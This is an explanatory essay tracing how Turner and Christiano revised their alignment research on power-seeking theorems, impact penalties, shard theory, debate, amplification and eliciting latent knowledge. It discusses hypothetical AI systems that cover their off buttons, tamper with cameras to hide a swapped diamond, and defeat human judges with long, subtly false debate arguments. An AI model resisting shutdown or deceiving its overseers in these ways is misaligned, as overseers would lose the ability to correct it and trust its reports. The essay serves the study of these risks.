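Turner gave his reasons in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that systems trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards, will not come to value the reward itself above all else. He also argues that a reward function should not be read as a utility function, and that it mechanically changes the network.

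In many common training methods, rewarding an action adjusts the network's internal settings so that it becomes more likely to act the same way in similar situations. Suppose developers reward a robot for picking up litter. Turner describes this as strengthening whatever in the network led to the reward, such as recognising litter, looking for it and putting it away, rather than as telling the robot how good it is for the litter to be gone. The robot may end up caring about litter or about tidy floors, or it may have a set of habits that no single goal describes.

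The household robot's optimal policy was to cover its off button. But if the robot never happened to do this during training, no reward followed that action, so training never strengthened it. The robot may instead have learned to clean whatever room it is in and to stop when someone presses the button. The theorem about the reward function is still true, but it describes the optimal policy, and training produced a different one.

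To use the theorems to predict what a trained system will do, we therefore have to assume that it pursues the reward function, and does so well even in situations it never met in training. If Turner is right, we can't assume this in general, but trained systems might still resist shutdown. If the robot covers the button a few times during training and earns extra points, training will strengthen the habit. A system might also form its own goals and work out that shutdown would stop it from achieving them.

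*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, a reply on the forum, calls Turner's two claims true and important but restates them more narrowly. As the title implies, reward is still a target for people who try to make AI systems more capable. Their efforts to obtain high-scoring systems could bring trained policies closer to the optimum than a single training run would, so the gap may become narrower than it is in the robot example.

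### From optimal to retargetable

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) addressed the objection that trained systems are not optimal. They noticed that the counting argument needs only an agent whose choices change in the right way when somebody changes its settings, even if the agent doesn't always pick the best outcome.

They return to Pac-Man, simplified to three final outcomes: death by ghost, a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, of which two make death best and four make survival best. They then consider any decision procedure whose input is some setting, which may be a utility function, a reward function or just a number. The procedure is retargetable from death to survival if, for every setting that leads it to favour death, some reshuffling of that setting leads it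 to favour survival.

Their stronger definition counts the reshufflings. A procedure is n-retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if it meets these conditions:

- For each setting under which it favours A, there are n reshufflings under which it favours B.
- All the reshuffled settings are ones that the procedure could actually receive.
- No two of them are the same, even if they started from different settings.

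It follows that, in every orbit, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. For the household robot, A is off, B is the three parking places, and n is 3. The swaps in the table are the reshufflings. The new theorem guarantees the 3 to 1 majority, which the original definition of "most" did not guarantee. In the first paper, the team had asked whether more symmetries strengthen the incentive to seek power, and this theorem gives one answer.

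Turner and Tadepalli show that the procedure can be very unlike a rational agent. One of their examples receives a number from 1 to 6 and goes to the ghost only if the number is 1. It is retargetable because one can replace the 1 with any other number. Another ignores its setting and picks an outcome at random. It survives two times out of three, so every setting favours survival. A procedure that chooses the ghost at every setting is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it. Turner has also listed agents that maximise expected utility, agents that minimise it, agents that settle for a good enough outcome, and, under certain modelling assumptions, agents trained by reinforcement learning.

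The random procedure also shows that "seek" is used in a sense far from its ordinary meaning. A robot that picked one of its four final states at random would avoid shutdown three times out of four, but it wouldn't want to stay on or resist an owner who reached for the button. The theorem establishes that settings tend to lead to the larger set of outcomes. People who worry about power-seeking AI usually imagine a system that works out how to keep its power when someone tries to take it away. Getting from the theorem to that kind of system requires knowing how the system makes its decisions.

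Turner and Tadepalli also consider a more complicated case, Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which rewards are rare and traps are deadly. They divide the five possible first moves into moving down and the other four. A player that takes the first move with the highest reward is 4-retargetable towards the other four, so at least four times as many reward functions lead it to choose one of those as lead it to move down. They then consider the whole training process, which takes a reward function and produces a policy. In this case, the training process may be retargetable, and the trained policy may seek power.

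Turner and Tadepalli argue that training will become more retargetable as methods improve, because people want general-purpose systems that they can direct to many different tasks. This is plausible, but the definition requires that swapping the rewards for "off" and "kitchen" also swaps the robot's behaviour. If it doesn't, the counting argument fails. Suppose that robots of a certain make learn early in training to stop on request, and that no later reward undoes the habit. Their training process would favour shutdown whatever the later rewards, like the procedure that always picks the ghost, and the theorem would give no reason to expect them to resist.

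The theorem also counts every setting equally, as the first paper did with reward functions. The procedure with six numbers avoids the ghost for five of them, but always goes to the ghost when set to 1. Developers choose their settings deliberately and change them after seeing the results. So the theorem is most useful for settings that people can't choose or don't understand, and much less useful for ones they can test.

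The sequel also relies partly on optimality. It counts a trained policy as power-seeking if the policy leads to states with a high average optimal value, so it still measures power by what an ideal agent could do from those states. In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli admit to using "reward function" somewhat loosely, as if it described a trained agent's goals, and cite Turner's argument that reward changes how a network generalises without ensuring that it pursues reward in new situations. Ngo's point about learned goals therefore applies to the sequel too, though less strongly, because a procedure can be retargetable without pursuing reward at all.

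### What Turner kept, and where readers can learn of it

Turner assessed both papers when he announced that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted the sequel in 2022. He wrote that both mistakenly treat reward as the agent's target, the first paper "super strongly" and the sequel less so. He called the study of optimal policies misleading for thinking about alignment. But he was still proud of the first paper, which he considered well written within its scope, and still found the sequel's theory beautiful. He thought the sequel, unlike the first paper, had a chance of applying to realistic agents and training, and was better for explaining concerns about power-seeking to machine learning researchers.

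He was still uneasy about publicising the paper. He felt that sharing it would only make things worse, because he thought the usual worries about utility maximisation were subtly misguided. By then he was much more excited about shard theory, his account of how training forms an agent's values.

He still thought the results were informative about decision-makers that "care about things", such as how many diamonds a decision will produce. This agrees with his comment to Ngo about utility functions inside an agent, and it leaves the theorems a smaller role. If a trained system comes to plan towards outcomes, many of the goals it might have would give it a reason to avoid shutdown. Shuffling reward functions can't show which goals training tends to produce, so that still requires other evidence.

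Turner recorded the change in several places, most clearly in a note dated 16 May 2023 at the top of the forum post. He explains there that the post gives a "cripplingly unrealistic picture" of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. In one copy of the post he adds that reward functions are not goals, real policies are not optimal, and reward usually serves to update the network. He expects the post to harm readers' intuitions unless they have already absorbed his argument about reward, which he recommends above everything else he has written on alignment. He also points them to the sequel. The note therefore passes all five checks. By itself, however, it may lead readers to give up more than Turner has, since "practically irrelevant" rules out the use he still sees in the theorems for agents with internal goals.

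The first paper has a milder warning, which leaves out the verdict Turner gave on the forum. The copy in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, a page in an online collection on AI risk, has a footnote where the introduction equates optimal policies with highly intelligent agents. It begins, "This paper assumes that reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals." Turner and colleagues add that this is sometimes roughly true, as for a chess program rewarded only for winning, and sometimes false, and they refer to Turner's 2022 argument. Turner judged the updated version "at least passable" in this respect.

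Some readers will not see the footnote, because NeurIPS published its version of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) the year before Turner made his argument about reward, and other copies without the footnote are also in circulation. These copies still include the team's warnings that learned policies are rarely optimal and that the team has proved nothing about superintelligence. But the discussion also says that agents which optimise average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". That sentence is about ideal agents, but a reader could easily take it as a forecast about real ones.

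Turner's views on the risk from advanced AI have also changed. He had considered the first paper's gloomier tone about that risk a point in its favour. In September 2024 he added that he no longer felt so gloomy about the technical problem of alignment, and that most of the danger he still expected came from people misusing AI. Earlier that year he had published a post titled *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, where "x-risk" means existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

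## Why did Turner stop working on impact measures and on shard theory?

Turner also stopped working on two other frameworks in 2022. He gave up impact measures, which are rules for penalising an AI that does anything drastic, because he no longer expected them to help with advanced AI. He still thought shard theory, his account of how training forms values, was broadly correct, but he stopped developing it because he was worn out, felt that readers kept misunderstanding him, and had too little evidence.

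### Penalising changes in what an AI can do

Turner worked on impact measures from the spring of 2018 to June 2022. He thought it would be hard to tell an AI exactly what people want, such as a clean room, but easier to identify and penalise actions that are a big deal. An AI with a roughly correct goal and a good penalty might do useful work without causing a disaster.

Turner concluded that an event has an impact on people when it changes their ability to get what they want, which he called their attainable utility. A bomb matters because it ruins people's lives, and nobody would care if it went off in an empty desert. He thought other researchers were wrong to measure impact as change in the physical state of the world.

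His method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), applies this idea to the AI's own abilities. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalises each action by how much it changes the AI's ability to reach them, compared with doing nothing. In a simple version, the AI's reward for taking action a in situation s is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ / N) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

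- R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for the task.
- N is the number of auxiliary goals, and Σ adds up the terms for all of them.
- Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the AI could expect under auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible.
- ∅ is the action of doing nothing.
- λ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

The vertical bars mean that a gain in ability costs as much as a loss. Suppose the household robot earns one point per room, and its owner usually switches it off in the afternoon. Its two auxiliary goals are to put a vase on a shelf and to be on the porch in the evening. With invented numbers, and each plan treated as a single action, the calculation looks like this:

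| Plan | Rooms cleaned | Q for vase | Q for porch | Average change | Reward if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean around the vase | 3 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Clean straight through and smash the vase | 4 | 0 | 5.5 | 3.25 | 0.75 |
| Cover the off button, then clean | 6 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

Without a penalty, the robot covers its off button. With the penalty set to λ = 1, it cleans around the vase, because covering the button would make it better able to achieve both auxiliary goals and so incur a 4-point penalty.

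The robot does nothing if λ is above 6, and it covers the button again if λ is below about 0.86. Turner suggested starting with a heavy penalty and lowering it until the AI does something reasonable. This works in the example because cleaning around the vase is the first useful plan to become worthwhile as the penalty falls. In general, it works if catastrophic plans require far more power than reasonable ones, for instance ten times as much.

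The choice of auxiliary goals also matters, because a robot with only the porch goal would smash the vase even with λ = 1. Turner's experiments with random goals were more encouraging. In small grid worlds, agents trained with AUP reached a target without side effects such as pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner or disabling their own off-switch. In a 2020 paper he moved to a large, chaotic game in which the agent earned reward for destroying red dots and finishing the level, while fragile green patterns lay in its way. The game's reward included no penalty for damaging the patterns, but an agent trained with AUP avoided them, using a single randomly generated auxiliary goal.

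### Seven credences

Turner spent about 700 hours over nine months on *Reframing Impact*. In it he distinguished the formula from the idea behind it, which is that an AI should pursue its goal without gaining power. A paperclip-making AI that followed this idea would make production a little more efficient but would not copy itself or build lots of factories.

The idea relies on Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture, which says that the best policies for goals that conflict with human values tend to cause catastrophes because those policies seek power. If that is right, an AI that gains no power has little reason to cause a catastrophe, even if nobody has told it what people value. Turner accepted that such an AI could not secure humanity's future by itself, since that would take power.

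In the last post he attached a credence, his degree of confidence, to each of his main claims:

| Claim | Credence |
|---|---|
| Attainable utility theory describes how people feel impact | 95% |
| The idea behind AUP prevents catastrophe, if the conjecture is true | 85% |
| Agents that powerful reinforcement learning trains on arbitrary reward signals generally try to take over the world | 75% |
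| The catastrophic convergence conjecture is true | 70% |
| Some version of AUP solves side-effect problems for a very wide range of real tasks, with AI below human level | 65% |
| For superhuman AI, it is better to penalise gains in the ability to reach its own goal than in the ability to reach others | 65% |
| A simple formula exists for an objective that avoids catastrophe | 25% |

Multiplying the second and fourth figures (0.85 × 0.70) gives about a 60 per cent chance that the conjecture holds and the idea works. Turner was much less sure that anyone could write it down simply.

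He qualified two of the figures in footnotes. The footnote on the conjecture said that Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who also worked on impact measures, had given intuitions against one of the distinctions behind it. The footnote on the claim about taking over the world said that his power-seeking theorems rest on unrealistic assumptions, though he still found them informative. His 75 per cent confidence in that claim is the figure hardest to reconcile with his later argument that trained systems need not pursue reward. His website still shows all seven figures, without a note about his later views.

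Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who had given feedback on the sequence, pointed out to Turner that the penalty is meant to protect people's ability to get what they want, but it measures the AI's ability to get what the AI wants. The two might be linked if both depend on how much power the AI has. Shah doubted that the proposed formula would keep that power low unless the penalty was so strong that the AI did nothing.

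Shah also couldn't see how an AI could optimise for something without becoming more able to optimise for it. Turner compared it to telling a factory manager to make a lot of paperclips this month without increasing production capacity. Shah replied that he understood this instruction only because Turner had named something that was forbidden. He asked whether the manager could repair broken machines or make people work longer hours, and what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. Turner called these good questions and said he still had the intuition that there was something to the idea. Until someone answers them, it is hard to tell what the 85 per cent probability refers to.

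### Why Turner gave up on AUP

Some people had doubted the programme from early on. Habryka recommended a grant for it, but wrote that he would have recommended less money or none if researchers he trusted had not been excited about the work. He worried that it might divert attention from more promising approaches. In *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* (2019), Turner asked people to explain such doubts and promised not to argue back in the post.

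The research had possible uses besides a penalty on a powerful AI. *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* covers three direct uses: a safeguard against mistakes in an AI's utility function, a precaution when testing dangerous systems, and a limit on early systems with narrow tasks. The fourth is "deconfusion", which means clearing up muddled concepts so that other work can proceed. Turner soon relied on this last use. About two years before he finished his doctorate, he replied to criticism from Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, that he broadly shared the pessimism about the use case but not about the usefulness of the research.

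Turner gave more specific objections in his 2021 AXRP interview. He said the approach did not engage with inner alignment, the problem of whether a system adopts the objective it is trained on. AUP changes the reward function, so it does not directly address a system that learns some other goal. He also expected people to turn a "knob" too far, presumably the one that sets how much impact the AI may have.

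In *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), a post mostly about his own mistakes, Turner wrote that AUP is "pointless for AGI alignment" (AGI is AI with general abilities like a person's). He thought he should have stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking much earlier. In 2019 Daniel Filan, who later interviewed him for AXRP, had advised him to put together a complete picture of the alignment problem. Turner told himself he needed to read more first, and in the meantime he kept proving theorems because it felt good to finish them.

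In that post, Turner says that he lost hope in AUP, and in several other people's approaches, soon after Quintin Pope introduced him to the ideas behind shard theory. He admits that his new understanding did not seem to supply any specific objections to the older approaches. He explains that he had clung to them because he was confused about alignment, and could admit his doubts only when he had something else to hope for. This account is candid, but it gives a researcher with a similar idea very little help in deciding whether to pursue it. The objections from the interview are more useful for that.

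Krakovna replied that she agreed about impact measures, "apart from deconfusion", and had also moved on from them. But she thought the work on power-seeking was useful, and asked why Turner wished he had stopped it sooner. Turner said it seemed implausible to him that people would one day say alignment might not have been solved without that work. Krakovna found it plausible, and said she often used his paper to explain the danger to machine learning researchers at DeepMind.

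Turner has since judged AUP a little less harshly. In October 2024 he wrote on his website that low-impact work had "not yet mattered" for AGI, and gave a reason he had not given in the 2022 post. When he began, he expected advanced AI to come from robotics and from training agents in simulated games. Instead, systems learned language and general concepts first. He found it hard to imagine that a robot built on such a system would know its owner wanted a clean room and still break vases to finish faster, though it might break some by accident because it was not yet competent.

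That is a good reply to the worry about machines that take instructions too literally, but it doesn't help with a system that understands what its owner wants and has other aims. Turner would like AI agents to check with him before they do anything drastic, and he still thinks AUP might help train that habit into them, though he adds that asking them may be enough.

### Many drives instead of one goal

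In early 2022, Pope asked Turner why neuroscientists, who know how the brain's reward system works, don't "wirehead", that is, stimulate it directly to feel pleasure forever. Evolution can't have prepared humans for that specific temptation. Pope took this as a sign that people's values hold up in new situations better than alignment researchers would expect, and that the way people form values might be a guide to training AI.

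He and Turner developed shard theory as their answer. They hold that reinforcement builds many drives, which they call shards, each tied to the kind of situation in which it formed, instead of one goal that the learner pursues everywhere. For example, someone's concern for a friend called Bill probably formed mostly when Bill was around, so it is strongest when they can see him. What a person does at any moment depends on which shards are active and how strong each one is. To predict how somebody will behave when they see their mother again, we would ask whether the last visit was pleasant and whether they are shy or tired, rather than work out the best means to a fixed life goal.

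If an AI maximises a single goal, even a small error in that goal may be disastrous, but in an AI with a mixture of shards, concern for people can influence decisions even though other shards are imperfect. The stronger that concern is, the better. At the time, Turner thought there was about a 5 per cent chance that Pope's ideas led fairly directly to solving the alignment problem. He decided this was enough to justify publicising them, although he expected to end up looking a little silly.

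Krakovna objected that shard theory was too informal. Its proponents used words like "motivations" without defining them, so it was hard to tell whether their claims conflicted with anyone else's. She had read nothing that ruled out describing a shard as a small agent with its own utility function that is active only in certain situations. Other readers thought shard theory restated what many machine learning researchers already assume, that a neural network is a bundle of rules of thumb. Turner answered that those researchers usually imagine shallow rules, whereas he meant interlocking ones from which intelligence gradually develops.

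### How the theory stopped

Turner and Pope began with posts meant to teach readers what they would need to know to understand shard theory, as Turner explained in a footnote to his 2022 retrospective. His website lists twelve posts in the sequence, and he never got much further.

Turner explained why he stopped working on shard theory in a comment replying to another user, who had complained that the theory's advocates ignored its most interesting question, how a rational agent could emerge from a collection of shards. Turner replied that he had written about this once. He had more to say about the theory, but he "got stuck and burned out" before he could get past the introductory material. Some people told him that everyone already knew that material, or that they had invented it long ago, though they did not seem to him to understand it. He felt that he was failing to communicate many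 of his intuitions. More theory also seemed less important when he hadn't yet confirmed by experiment that real systems develop several shards. He wrote that he had grown sick of posting on the site and decided to get results instead.

In 2024 he added that Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, had persuaded him that arguing online achieves little. As Turner remembers it, Critch advised him to do something other people can't do, show them, and let them ask how.

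So Turner spent early 2023 examining a small neural network that steered a mouse through mazes. He and his collaborators expected the network to have several goals that depended on the situation, and they report finding them. They could often send the mouse to a place they chose by changing a single number inside the network, and they could make it ignore the cheese by subtracting a pattern of internal activity linked to cheese. This work led to steering vectors, patterns that researchers add to a network's activity to change its behaviour, and Turner's team soon applied them to a language model. The maze results support the theory in one small system. They are much weaker evidence about whether a large model's behaviour comes from a mixture of shards, and Turner finds it harder to say what the shards of a chatbot would be.

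In January 2025, Turner called one of his own results slight evidence against shard theory and against his understanding of how models work. If a language model has a truthful mode that isn't always strongly active, a steering vector ought to strengthen it. At Google DeepMind, he and a colleague used steering vectors to raise two Gemini models' scores on a test of truthfulness by more than ten percentage points. After Google updated the models, careful prompting did at least as well as steering, and the project ended.

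Turner still considered shard theory broadly correct in October 2024, but he regretted how he and Pope had presented it. He wished he had stated the claims as separate propositions, so that others could have criticised them more easily and he could have found his mistakes sooner. This is close to Krakovna's complaint. He also wished he had called it a "frame" instead of a theory, because the name confused people.

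Shard theory may still be formalized mathematically. As of June 2026, *Team Shard*, a page for applicants to MATS, a training programme in alignment research, listed "Formalizing shard theory" among the projects that Turner's group would supervise. Pope seems not to have publicly explained why the theoretical work stopped.

### Where Turner records his changes of mind

Readers won't find most of this in the original work. On Turner's website, the description of the shard theory sequence omits that he stopped working on it. In a footnote there, Turner claims that later experiments strongly support the theory, so readers learn of the maze results but not of the disappointing ones with Gemini. The description of *Reframing Impact* has no warning either, but the description of his sequence on power-seeking has a note that many of its posts wrongly treat reward functions as specifying goals.

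The website also has a page where he looks back on each of his research programmes. It includes his October 2024 remarks on AUP and shard theory. He also writes there that he sometimes fantasises about retracting his first power-seeking paper, so that it stops misleading people about trained systems.

On a separate page, Turner lists claims he got wrong, with dates and reasons, an idea he took from the blogger Scott Alexander. In an entry from July 2022, he writes that he had spent thousands of hours on theorems without realising that trained systems need not pursue reward. He also lists his prediction that steering vectors would make models generally more truthful. He does not list AUP or any of the seven credences.

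## Why did Paul Christiano's group move from amplification and debate to other problems?

Paul Christiano and his colleagues had hoped that iterated amplification and debate would let people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Both methods break a hard question into small ones that a person can judge. The group found that a dishonest system can break up a question so that nobody can find the mistake, and that some of what a system learns from data can't be broken into small questions at all. Christiano wanted a method that would work in the worst case he could think of, so he looked for another one.

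### One question, two methods

Beth Barnes, who worked on debate with Christiano at OpenAI, explained amplification and debate with the example of choosing a travel destination in an April 2021 episode of AXRP. Suppose Maria has to choose between Lisbon and Oslo for a week in April.

In amplification, Maria first answers small questions, such as which of two hotels is cheaper, and developers train a model to imitate her. She then takes a larger question, such as which city would cost less, splits it into five small ones and gives them to copies of the model. Developers train a second model to imitate Maria and her five helpers together. Next she splits a still larger question among copies of the second model, and so on. If she always splits a question into five, the first model does the work of one Maria, the second of 6, the third of 31 and the eleventh of about 12 million. Christiano calls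 the imagined tree of consultations HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH".

Christiano set out the method in his 2018 sequence *Iterated Amplification*. In the preface, he hoped that a team of the best systems so far would always be fit to oversee the training of a slightly smarter one. If so, every later system would have good intentions, because the chain starts with a well-meaning person. He called amplification a research programme rather than a finished solution, but also the most concrete framework anyone had for aligning powerful machine learning systems.

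*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the other method, debate. Two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a person decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Developers train the agents by having them play this zero-sum game against each other.

In Maria's case, one agent argues for Lisbon and the other for Oslo. The Oslo agent says Lisbon would cost too much, the Lisbon agent answers that this depends on the hotel, and they narrow the dispute until Maria only has to check the price of one room. If the argument has ten levels and every question splits into five, the full tree has about 12 million questions, but Maria follows a single path of ten choices. The agents know the tree better than she does, and the honest one should lead her to the weak point in its opponent's case.

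Irving and colleagues supported this hope with a result from the theory of computation. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with little time can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long that takes. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Nobody expected real systems to have that, but the group hoped that clever systems would come close enough.

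### What happened when people debated

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe tests in which people debated physics questions before a human judge. Workers from an online platform were poor judges, partly because they weren't paying attention. The team then accepted as judges only people who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly. They also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, because the judge was supposed to know less than the debaters.

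Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the team changed the rules to stop them:

| What the dishonest debater did | Rule that the team added |
|---|---|
| Avoided precise answers and steered away from weak points | Debaters state separate claims, and the next round is about one disputed claim |
| Made true claims that together gave a false impression | The opponent may dispute whether the claims support the answer |
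| Said something vague and chose its meaning later | The opponent may question a copy of the debater, saved when the debater made the statement |
| Returned to the same question again and again | A debater pays part of the score to choose where the debate goes next |

Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so in the tests a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

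One tactic still worked under all these rules. A dishonest debater could give a long argument in which almost every step was true, leaving the honest debater sure that the conclusion was false but unable to tell which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they can tell, someone can construct such an argument for every physics question they studied. Honest arguments were also long. In two that they published, less than half of the argument came to about 30 claims, and the debaters' largest disagreement on any final point was between roughly 100 per cent and 96 per cent confidence. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single point, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unrealistic.

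The team published examples of these arguments, but no count of how often judges went wrong. When a reader asked whether they had given the arguments to other experts to look for the flaws, the answer was "Not systematically". The tests therefore show that skilled people can build such arguments and that the team found no way to tell them from honest ones. They leave open how often the tactic would succeed in a large trial, and whether AI systems would be better or worse at it than people.

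### One false step in a thousand

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic that makes the problem easy to calculate. Suppose a dishonest debater wants to defend a false claim F. The debater picks another claim, A, which has an even chance of being true, and argues:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these steps is false. If A is true, step 2 is false, because F is false. If A is false, step 1 is false and step 2 is true, because an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false. Neither debater knows whether A is true, so neither knows which step is wrong. The dishonest debater then defends each step in the same way with two new claims, which makes four steps, one of them false, and can keep splitting steps this way.

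Now suppose that the judge checks steps at random:

| Times the debater splits | Steps | Chance that one check finds the false step | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 25% | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 922 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.0001% | 943,719 |

After ten splits, a judge who checks one step will accept the false argument 1,023 times out of 1,024. An honest argument of the same length passes every time, and the judge can't tell the two apart without checking most of the steps.

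The honest debater was supposed to make random checks unnecessary. If this debater knew at each split which half contained the false step, they could lead the judge to it in ten choices. But a debater who has to guess is right half the time at each split, so the chance of ten right guesses in a row is again 1 in 1,024.

The judge could impose a huge penalty whenever a check fails, but that works only if the judge hardly ever makes mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejects 1 per cent of true steps, an honest argument fails its check about ten times as often as the dishonest one would fail with a perfect judge.

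Judges could also refuse to believe long arguments whose steps all depend on each other, but then they would have to reject many true conclusions. Barnes and Christiano illustrate the difficulty with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known not to be prime, although nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but anyone who could reliably say which could find the factors. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain why nobody should expect to find the error. They saw no similar solution for the physics arguments.

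Barnes and Christiano think that an expert can often be right to be 90 per cent confident in an answer and still be unable to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. A travel agent, for example, may know from experience that a plan for a week's trip won't work, without being able to say which of its thousand small assumptions is false.

The group had hoped that debate and amplification could confirm any claim supported by an argument in understandable steps, even an argument far too long to write down. They now call this hope "overly optimistic". In complexity theory terms, they lowered their expectations from NEXP to MA. NEXP is even larger than PSPACE, and their rule about questioning saved copies had seemed to bring it within reach. MA contains, roughly, the problems whose answers have a proof short enough to write out and check. They still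 think that debate may let people verify arguments too large to follow alone, but only if those arguments are small compared with the computation used in training, or sound enough to survive a few mistakes.

Barnes and Christiano credit Geoffrey Irving and others with raising the general problem years before. Their contribution was to find that dishonest people could often create it in ordinary language. They explained the equivalent problem for amplification in reply to a comment. A question can be split into parts that include some the model doesn't know how to answer, and the people in charge can't always tell this from a good split without going through the whole tree. They promised a post about it, but another reader later looked for it without success.

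### Knowledge that doesn't come apart

Christiano left OpenAI around the start of 2021. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session that spring, he said he left largely because he wanted to work on more theoretical issues. He has denied that he went back to theory because amplification had failed.

In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) explains how he chooses what to work on. He proposes a way of training an AI, then looks for a plausible story in which that training produces a system that deceives people and resists correction. If he finds one, he drops or changes the proposal, even if the story is unlikely. He put the chance of finding a method that survives this test at 25 to 50 per cent. Many people told him that no method could, and he admitted that this was one of his biggest concerns.

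Christiano's story of how amplification fails doesn't depend on a dishonest debater. In it, an AI watches a huge number of videos and learns a model of the world that predicts what cameras will show. The model also contains facts that no camera shows, such as what program a computer is running. The AI found this model by searching through huge amounts of data, and the intermediate results are too numerous to remember and would take too much computation to work out again. Nobody can split that search into small questions for Maria's helpers. Developers who refuse to use the model fall behind their competitors. If they do use it, the AI may choose a plan that ends with somebody tampering with the cameras, and the predicted video will still look good to the people who check it.

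Rohin Shah, the alignment researcher who had also questioned Turner's impact penalty, recalled a simpler case that people had raised early on. A person who knows only one of two languages can't translate between them by splitting the work into smaller tasks, because translation depends on patterns across millions of sentences that don't appear in any one small task. Shah asked what had made Christiano take this sort of objection more seriously.

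Christiano replied that he had always been able to tell some story in which amplification failed. Until mid-2017 he thought it might work without too many big changes, but by early 2018 he thought it needed fundamentally new ingredients. He said his later posts were largely an attempt to catch up in public with what he already believed. He also said the trouble with very large trees should have been obvious in advance, but too many other things might have been broken for him to give each enough attention. According to the forum's list of posts on *Iterated Amplification*, he published the preface on 10 November 2018, months after his view had changed. In it he called the method preliminary and listed the hopes it was based on, but did not say he now expected it to need fundamentally new ingredients.

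Christiano next proposed imitative generalization, in which developers search only through models that people can understand, perhaps with AI assistance, and pick one that is both plausible and good at predicting the data. Training usually searches through all possible models, including ones that nobody understands. Christiano soon found a way this proposal could fail too. If the best predictions come from a model that describes the world in terms of atoms, the search has no reason to include a description of how the atoms relate to things people care about, because that would make the model longer without improving its predictions. He noticed that this scenario is inconsistent as stated, because no computer can simulate in atomic detail a world that includes the computer itself. But he thought the problem would remain if the AI used concepts that were simpler than atoms and just as foreign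 to people.

Whether these stories justify abandoning a method depends on what the method is for. Christiano wrote that Irving had never been as worried as he was, partly because Irving wanted something good enough to work in practice. A translation system might never meet the situation in Christiano's story, and debate might still catch many ordinary mistakes. Christiano's standard makes sense if developers have to choose a method before they know how powerful systems will think, but it rules out too many methods that could improve supervision of existing systems.

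### The camera and the diamond

In late 2021 a reader who had found the sequence through the forum's advice for beginners asked below the preface, *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?* Christiano replied in early November that he still considered amplification a plausible way to train systems beyond human ability. But he said it limited what those systems could do, and its trees could be only as large as the models' capability allowed. Those limits had led to imitative generalization, which he saw as a continuation of the same work. He added that his group was now looking at the hardest cases for such methods and would soon write about them.

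The forum's page for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit Christiano started after leaving OpenAI, dates the resulting report to 14 December. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents the problem through an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI controls the vault's machinery and chooses actions by predicting what the camera will show. Some actions are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look fine.

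The AI's predictions are accurate, so in some sense it "knows" about the tampering. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proposes training an extra part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the AI's own understanding of events. Developers can train the reporter only on cases where people are sure of the answer. A reporter that honestly translates what the AI knows would get all of these cases right, but so would one that works out what a person watching the video would believe. The two give different answers only when the video misleads people, and developers have no reliable answers to train on in those cases, so nothing in the training favours the honest reporter.

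Christiano had used this camera story against amplification, but he and his colleagues now treat it as the problem to solve. They describe their method as a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" looks for a case where it fails. They concluded that none of the richer sets of training examples they tried was enough. They hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either have made significant progress towards a solution or understand clearly why the problem was hard.

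### Predicting failures without waiting for them

ARC next worked on heuristic arguments, which Christiano and two colleagues set out in a 2022 paper. A heuristic argument is a way to estimate something without proving it, for instance by presuming that two quantities are independent until somebody finds a connection between them. A mathematician estimating how often two nearby numbers are both prime might multiply the chances that each is prime, then correct the result on learning of a connection, such as the fact that one of two consecutive numbers is always even.

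*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by a researcher at ARC, uses the example of estimating what share of the numbers below 2³⁰, a little over a billion, have an even number of prime factors to show how this differs from testing. If someone checks 1,000 of the numbers and finds that 520 do, sampling gives an estimate of 52 per cent. Someone who presumes that each number is equally likely to have an even or odd number of prime factors, independently of the others, treats the 1,000 results as facts about those numbers only, so the estimate rises from 50 per cent to just 50.000002 per cent.

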